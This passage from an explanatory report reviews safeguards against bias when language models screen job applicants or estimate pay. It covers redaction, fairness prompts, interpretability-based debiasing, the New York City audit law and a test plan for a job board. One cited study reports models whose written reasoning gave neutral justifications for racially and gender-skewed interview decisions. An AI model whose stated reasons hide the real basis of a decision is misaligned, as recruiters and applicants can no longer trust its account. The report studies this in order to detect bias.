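Good documentation covers where a dataset came from, when and how its makers collected it, who or what labelled it, what is missing and what it should not be used for. For VietJobs, it would also be useful to report how many extracted salaries were wrong in a hand-checked sample. For a dataset that mixes stated and estimated pay, like El-Haj's, the most valuable documentation is a column that marks each estimate, because the column stays with the data when someone copies the file without the paper.

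Documenting a dataset's limits makes it harder for anyone who misuses the data to claim they didn't know, though it cannot prevent misuse. An employer that trained a screening tool on data marked "not for decisions about individuals" would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

A licence can make such advice a condition of use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, forbids unlawful discrimination in employment. This gives applicants little extra protection, since such discrimination is already illegal, but it gives Meta grounds to withdraw permission to use the models. A dataset licence could go further and forbid any use in selecting people or setting their pay.

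Restrictive licences are hard to enforce. Normally only the licensor can do so, and it first has to discover the breach, which is difficult because a finished recruitment product seldom shows what data its makers used. The researchers may not own what they are licensing, since employers or the job site wrote the advertisements, and copyright generally doesn't protect a bare fact such as a salary. Few university teams could afford to sue a company abroad. A restrictive licence will therefore mainly deter firms with careful lawyers, which may be the least likely to misuse the data. A ban on commercial use would also stop useful work, such as a job board checking its own estimates against the dataset.

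### Removing names and other clues

Automatic redaction misses some personal details. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read CVs. AcademicTransfer, a Dutch job platform that employs some of the researchers, runs the tool. Its redaction step removed 96.6% of surnames and 87.9% of phone numbers, so 1,000 CVs with one of each would still contain about 34 surnames and 121 phone numbers. This greatly improves privacy, but an employer could not call the redacted CVs anonymous.

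Redaction had only a small effect on fairness because the names on CVs had little effect on scores to begin with. Swapping them moved scores by about 0.6 points out of 100, and masking affiliations moved scores about twice as much. The developers deliberately keep the names of institutions because where a researcher has worked is relevant to an academic job. An institution's name can also be a proxy for personal characteristics that should not affect the score, and a redaction program cannot remove that information without also removing the relevant work history.

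Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such a proxy in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added membership of a college alumni network to CVs without names. Some candidates belonged to the network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others to that of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models inferred race from the college and treated the candidates differently. Leininger and colleagues found that wording can also survive redaction in German CVs.

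Redaction is still worth doing before a CV goes to an outside company. An employer will need the removed details to check whether the system treats groups differently, so it should keep them in a separate, restricted file if the law allows.

### Instructions in the prompt

In a study published in April 2026, Gerszberg and colleagues asked seven models whether candidates were qualified, whether to hire them and what to pay them. They tested two instructions, separately and together, against a plain prompt. One asked the model to give its reasons. The other told it to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly.

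Neither instruction reliably reduced bias. They worked best on pay, where the models had mostly favoured men, but did not remove the gap. In some cases they increased bias. When GPT-3.5 assessed candidates identified by pronouns, its hiring decisions showed no significant gender difference under the plain prompt (p = 0.26) but a highly significant one with the fairness statement. A model may treat a mention of diversity as a request to favour some candidates, though the study does not establish this.

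Asking for reasons also reduced the number of people the models hired, by 15 to 26% compared with the plain prompt and by 34 to 40% when the prompt already contained the fairness statement. An employer that added this instruction as a precaution could unintentionally reject many more applicants of every gender.

The study, which grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, is limited to models from 2023 and early 2024. Its bias score is also limited because it depends on whether a gap is statistically significant, not on how large it is. With 3,000 answers for each gender, a prompt that cut a hiring gap from ten percentage points to five would hardly change the score, because both gaps are clearly significant. The instructions may therefore have helped more than the score shows.

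Karvonen and Marks reached a similar conclusion with newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each of their prompts contained one of four warnings against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The models showed little bias in a simple test. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% despite the warnings, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

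The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications for the unequal decisions, so a recruiter who read it would have found nothing wrong. An employer can easily add a warning to the prompt, but should test the whole prompt exactly as its recruiters will use it.

### Changing the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and gender instead of telling the model to ignore it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. They gave the models texts that differed in race or gender, averaged the numbers for each group, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents the trait. If texts about men average 3 along the gender direction and texts about women average −1, the method sets every applicant's value to the midpoint, 1, and leaves the other directions unchanged.

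This reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every test, and usually to below 1%. It also worked on the CVs that revealed race only through a college, even though the directions came from unrelated, artificial texts. The models lost little general ability. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by 1 to 3.7% for a third.

These are the best results for any technical safeguard described here, but their scope is narrow. The method needs access to the numbers inside the model, so an organisation can use it on an open model it runs itself but not on ChatGPT or Claude. The tests covered race and gender, so age, disability or caste would each need its own direction and its own check. The tests also concerned interviews, and nobody seems to have shown that the same change removes a gap in pay estimates, where a model may have learned that some kinds of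 work pay less because women do them.

### Ranges and refusals

Showing a pay range instead of a single figure doesn't make an estimate fair. If a chatbot estimates $66,000 to $76,000 for a woman and $68,000 to $78,000 for a man in the same job, the ranges mostly overlap, but hers is $2,000 lower at both ends. Auditors should compare the ends of the ranges as well as the middle. Users may also remember only one end, so a job seeker could aim for the top and an employer for the bottom.

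A system can also withhold an estimate when it has too little information, much as the Census Bureau's model refers uncertain cases to clerks. Suppose a job board has 1,000 vacancies without stated pay, and the model has data on plenty of similar jobs for 700 of them. Its estimates are within 10% of the right figure for 525 of those 700, but for only 75 of the other 300. Withholding estimates for the 300 raises the share of good estimates from 60% to 75%, but it also removes 75 good ones.

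People with unusual jobs or in small towns lose these estimates, and they probably have the fewest other sources. If the model declines more often for jobs that mostly women do, women also get less help. A developer should publish the refusal rate for each group next to the error rate. Both safeguards make sense, but researchers seem not to have tested how either affects the pay people ask for or earn.

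### Testing on one's own data

A vendor's overall results can hide bias in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

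The researchers then examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants, even after correction for multiple comparisons. These positions received just over a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The games contained no names or career histories, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Language models may behave differently, but in any product's overall figures, good results for some employers can offset bad ones for others, so an employer needs the figures for its own vacancies.

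In the same data, 4% of the applicants who applied to ten positions received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. Even a careful employer would miss this, because each employer sees only its own rejection. Only the vendor, or researchers with access to its records, can discover that the vendor's models are rejecting the same person everywhere they apply.

A test on one's own data can also be too easy. Mohammadi and colleagues had a language model write 300 artificial CVs of four quality levels, and their tool sorted them almost perfectly. But they found that the language model had written longer CVs for better candidates, and sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates first. When they limited a new set of CVs to 700 to 800 words, the tool still did well. Before trusting a score, an employer should check whether a trivial rule can match it.

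### Human review, notice and appeal

Recruiters sometimes correct a model's suggestions and sometimes follow them, so having a person involved is not enough to show that a safeguard works. The design of the task matters more. The AcademicTransfer tool learns from a committee's judgements of a few CVs, suggests a reading order and flags cases for a second look when a judgement and its score disagree strongly. It never rejects anyone. In the artificial test, a committee reading in this order would find 95% of the suitable candidates after reading 49% of the CVs. If it stopped there, about 7 of the 150 suitable candidates would remain unread.

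With this tool, having people check the CVs the model was least sure about would have given the committee more to read, because those CVs were mostly poor ones it could otherwise have skipped. To find 95% of the suitable candidates, the committee would have had to read 82% of the CVs, compared with 65% if it had given the model no judgements. Occupation coding is different because someone has to settle the uncertain cases anyway.

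Applicants can catch errors that reviewers miss, but only if they know enough about how a decision was made. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that will require employers, from October 2027, to give notices naming the tool, its purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data come from. The legislature dropped an earlier requirement to give the main reasons for a rejection. Illinois has postponed its detailed rules on what such notices must contain.

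The accountant from Columbus would learn from such a notice that software had analysed her work history, but not that it had coded her as a bookkeeper. A more useful safeguard would be to show candidates their occupation code when they apply and let them correct it before any ranking. Some would exaggerate, but they can do that on a CV too, and the recruiter can check. An appeal after rejection helps less, because the employer may already have filled the job.

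### Logs, updates and small groups

If an applicant complains in May about a rejection in March, the employer has to know which version of the software was running and what cut-off it applied. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend recording both, along with vendor updates and any decision that a recruiter overrode. Without these logs, nobody can trace a fault or find the other people it affected, although the logs do not prevent harm themselves. They also contain personal data, so the employer needs a date for deleting them.

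A model update can make earlier test results out of date. When Achananuparp and Lim tested models' knowledge of the O\*NET list, GPT-4o averaged 92% and Llama 3 8B only 28%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 73%, did better than the more advanced Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a newer or stronger model won't necessarily know an occupation list better. Sharma and Molamohammadi suggest repeating bias tests at least quarterly and after every update. Repeating tests with real applicants is expensive, but an office can automatically rerun tests on a fixed set of coded jobs and paired CVs.

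Published tables need a different protection, called suppression, in which statistical offices leave out cells with few people. Suppose a pay table reports an average of $70,000 for the two accountants in a small town. If one of them earns $66,000, they can work out that the other earns $74,000. Offices must often leave out a second cell as well, because readers can work out a single missing cell from the total. If a table gives a total of 50 workers and the other cells add up to 47, the missing cell contains three.

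Suppressing results for small groups protects privacy but weakens fairness checks, since the smallest groups are dropped first. New York City's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Native American and Pacific Islander applicants are often missing from the results. An auditor can combine several years of data or give a restricted file to an independent researcher, which protects individuals while keeping the group in the analysis.

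### Do compulsory bias audits work?

New York City's audit law, in force since July 2023, is the best available test of mandatory audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the first six months. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage applications. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, and some may not hire in the city, so the missing audits do not prove that employers broke it.

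The audits had serious faults. Most used real applicants' records, but 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which would make almost any tool look fair. Others combined data from several employers, so readers could not tell how the tool had treated applicants at the firm that published the audit. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

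In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, which can change the result substantially. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.80. If another 60 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 25% (40 of 160) and the ratio 0.50. If the tool had selected all 60, the ratio would be 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published ratios and found that, in the worst case, 70% could be below 0.80. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants of unknown sex or race resembled the rest.

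Just over half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.80, which the law permits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, which suggests that many employers did not repeat the audit, though some may have stopped using the tool.

The state comptroller's December 2025 review partly explains this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had received very few complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls did not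 get through.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. In the early years, the city hardly checked the audits it required, so stricter enforcement may produce better ones. But there is still no evidence that the audits have made hiring fairer, because nobody has compared applicants' results before and after the audits.

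Independent public tests of face recognition systems named the vendors and led them to improve their products, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026). However, researchers build most such tests by hand and run them only once. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public register, a standard format and the preservation of old audits. These changes would make it much easier for outsiders to notice a bad result, but would not supply the missing data on applicants.

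### A plan for a job board

Suppose an American job board wants to show a pay estimate beside each vacancy that states no pay. The model's only input is the advertisement, so every visitor sees the same estimate. Before launch, the board collects 5,000 recent advertisements that state pay and were not used to build the model. It hides the pay from the model and runs four tests. The limits below are illustrative because neither the law nor research has set any.

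| Test | Stop the launch if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The median error is not at least 20% smaller than the error from quoting average pay for the occupation and region |
| Ranges | Fewer than 77% of jobs fall within their "80%" range, or fewer than 75% in any large occupational group |
| Counterfactual test | Changing a clue to sex moves the average estimate by more than 0.5%, or moves more than 1 in 100 estimates by over 5% |
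| Group error test | The average error differs by more than 2 percentage points between occupations in which most workers are women and those in which most are men |

The accuracy test is demanding. The best VietJobs model beat a much cruder rule, the average for all jobs, by only about 12%.

For the counterfactual test, the board makes 2,000 pairs of advertisements that differ in one detail, such as "waiter" and "waitress" or the first name of the contact person. It also runs unchanged advertisements twice to measure how much the estimates vary when the text stays the same. The 0.5% limit, which is $360 on a salary of $72,000, is strict because thousands of people may see each biased figure. The gaps of 1 to 3% that researchers found in several chatbots would exceed it. If the model fails, the board can delete such details from the text before the model reads it, and test again.

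The group error test detects a different problem, a gap in average error between groups. If estimates are 4% too low for nurses and teachers and 1% too high for engineers and drivers, the gap is five percentage points and the launch stops. The sample must be large enough to distinguish such a gap from chance. If errors have a standard deviation of 25%, chance alone can produce a gap of about three points with 500 advertisements in each group, or about 1.5 points with 2,000. The two tests conflict when employers pay men and women differently for the same work, but here the groups do different jobs, so a good model can pass both. Where advertisements ask for a man or a woman and offer different pay, the counterfactual test should take priority, because the estimates are used as advice.

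These limits will need adjusting. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, and recommends using a labelled sample to reset the threshold for each system. The board should set the limits before it sees the final results, or it will be tempted to relax a limit that the model has just failed to meet.

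All four tests use advertisements that state pay, but the estimates will appear on ones that do not. The board can ask several hundred employers that leave pay out of their advertisements to disclose it in confidence. If the estimates for these jobs are 10% too low on average, passing the four tests does not justify launching.

Visitors should see a pay range and its source, for example: "We estimate that this job pays $62,000 to $82,000. This is not the employer's offer. In tests, 8 in 10 similar jobs paid within the estimated range." A link can give the dates of the data and a way to report a mistake. Where the training data include fewer than 100 similar jobs with stated pay, the job board shows no estimate and links to the official average instead. The employer sees the estimate before publication and can replace it with the real pay.

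After launch, the board repeats the range and group error tests every month with new advertisements and counts complaints by occupation. It also hides the estimates on a random 5% of eligible vacancies. If employers who can see an estimate later advertise pay closer to it than employers who can't, the estimates are influencing the market, and the board should be more careful about estimates that are consistently too high or too low. The board marks every estimate in its database to keep it out of the next model's training data.

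When the provider announces a new version of the model, the board runs all four tests before switching. If the old version becomes unavailable before the new one has passed, the board hides the estimates until the new version passes.
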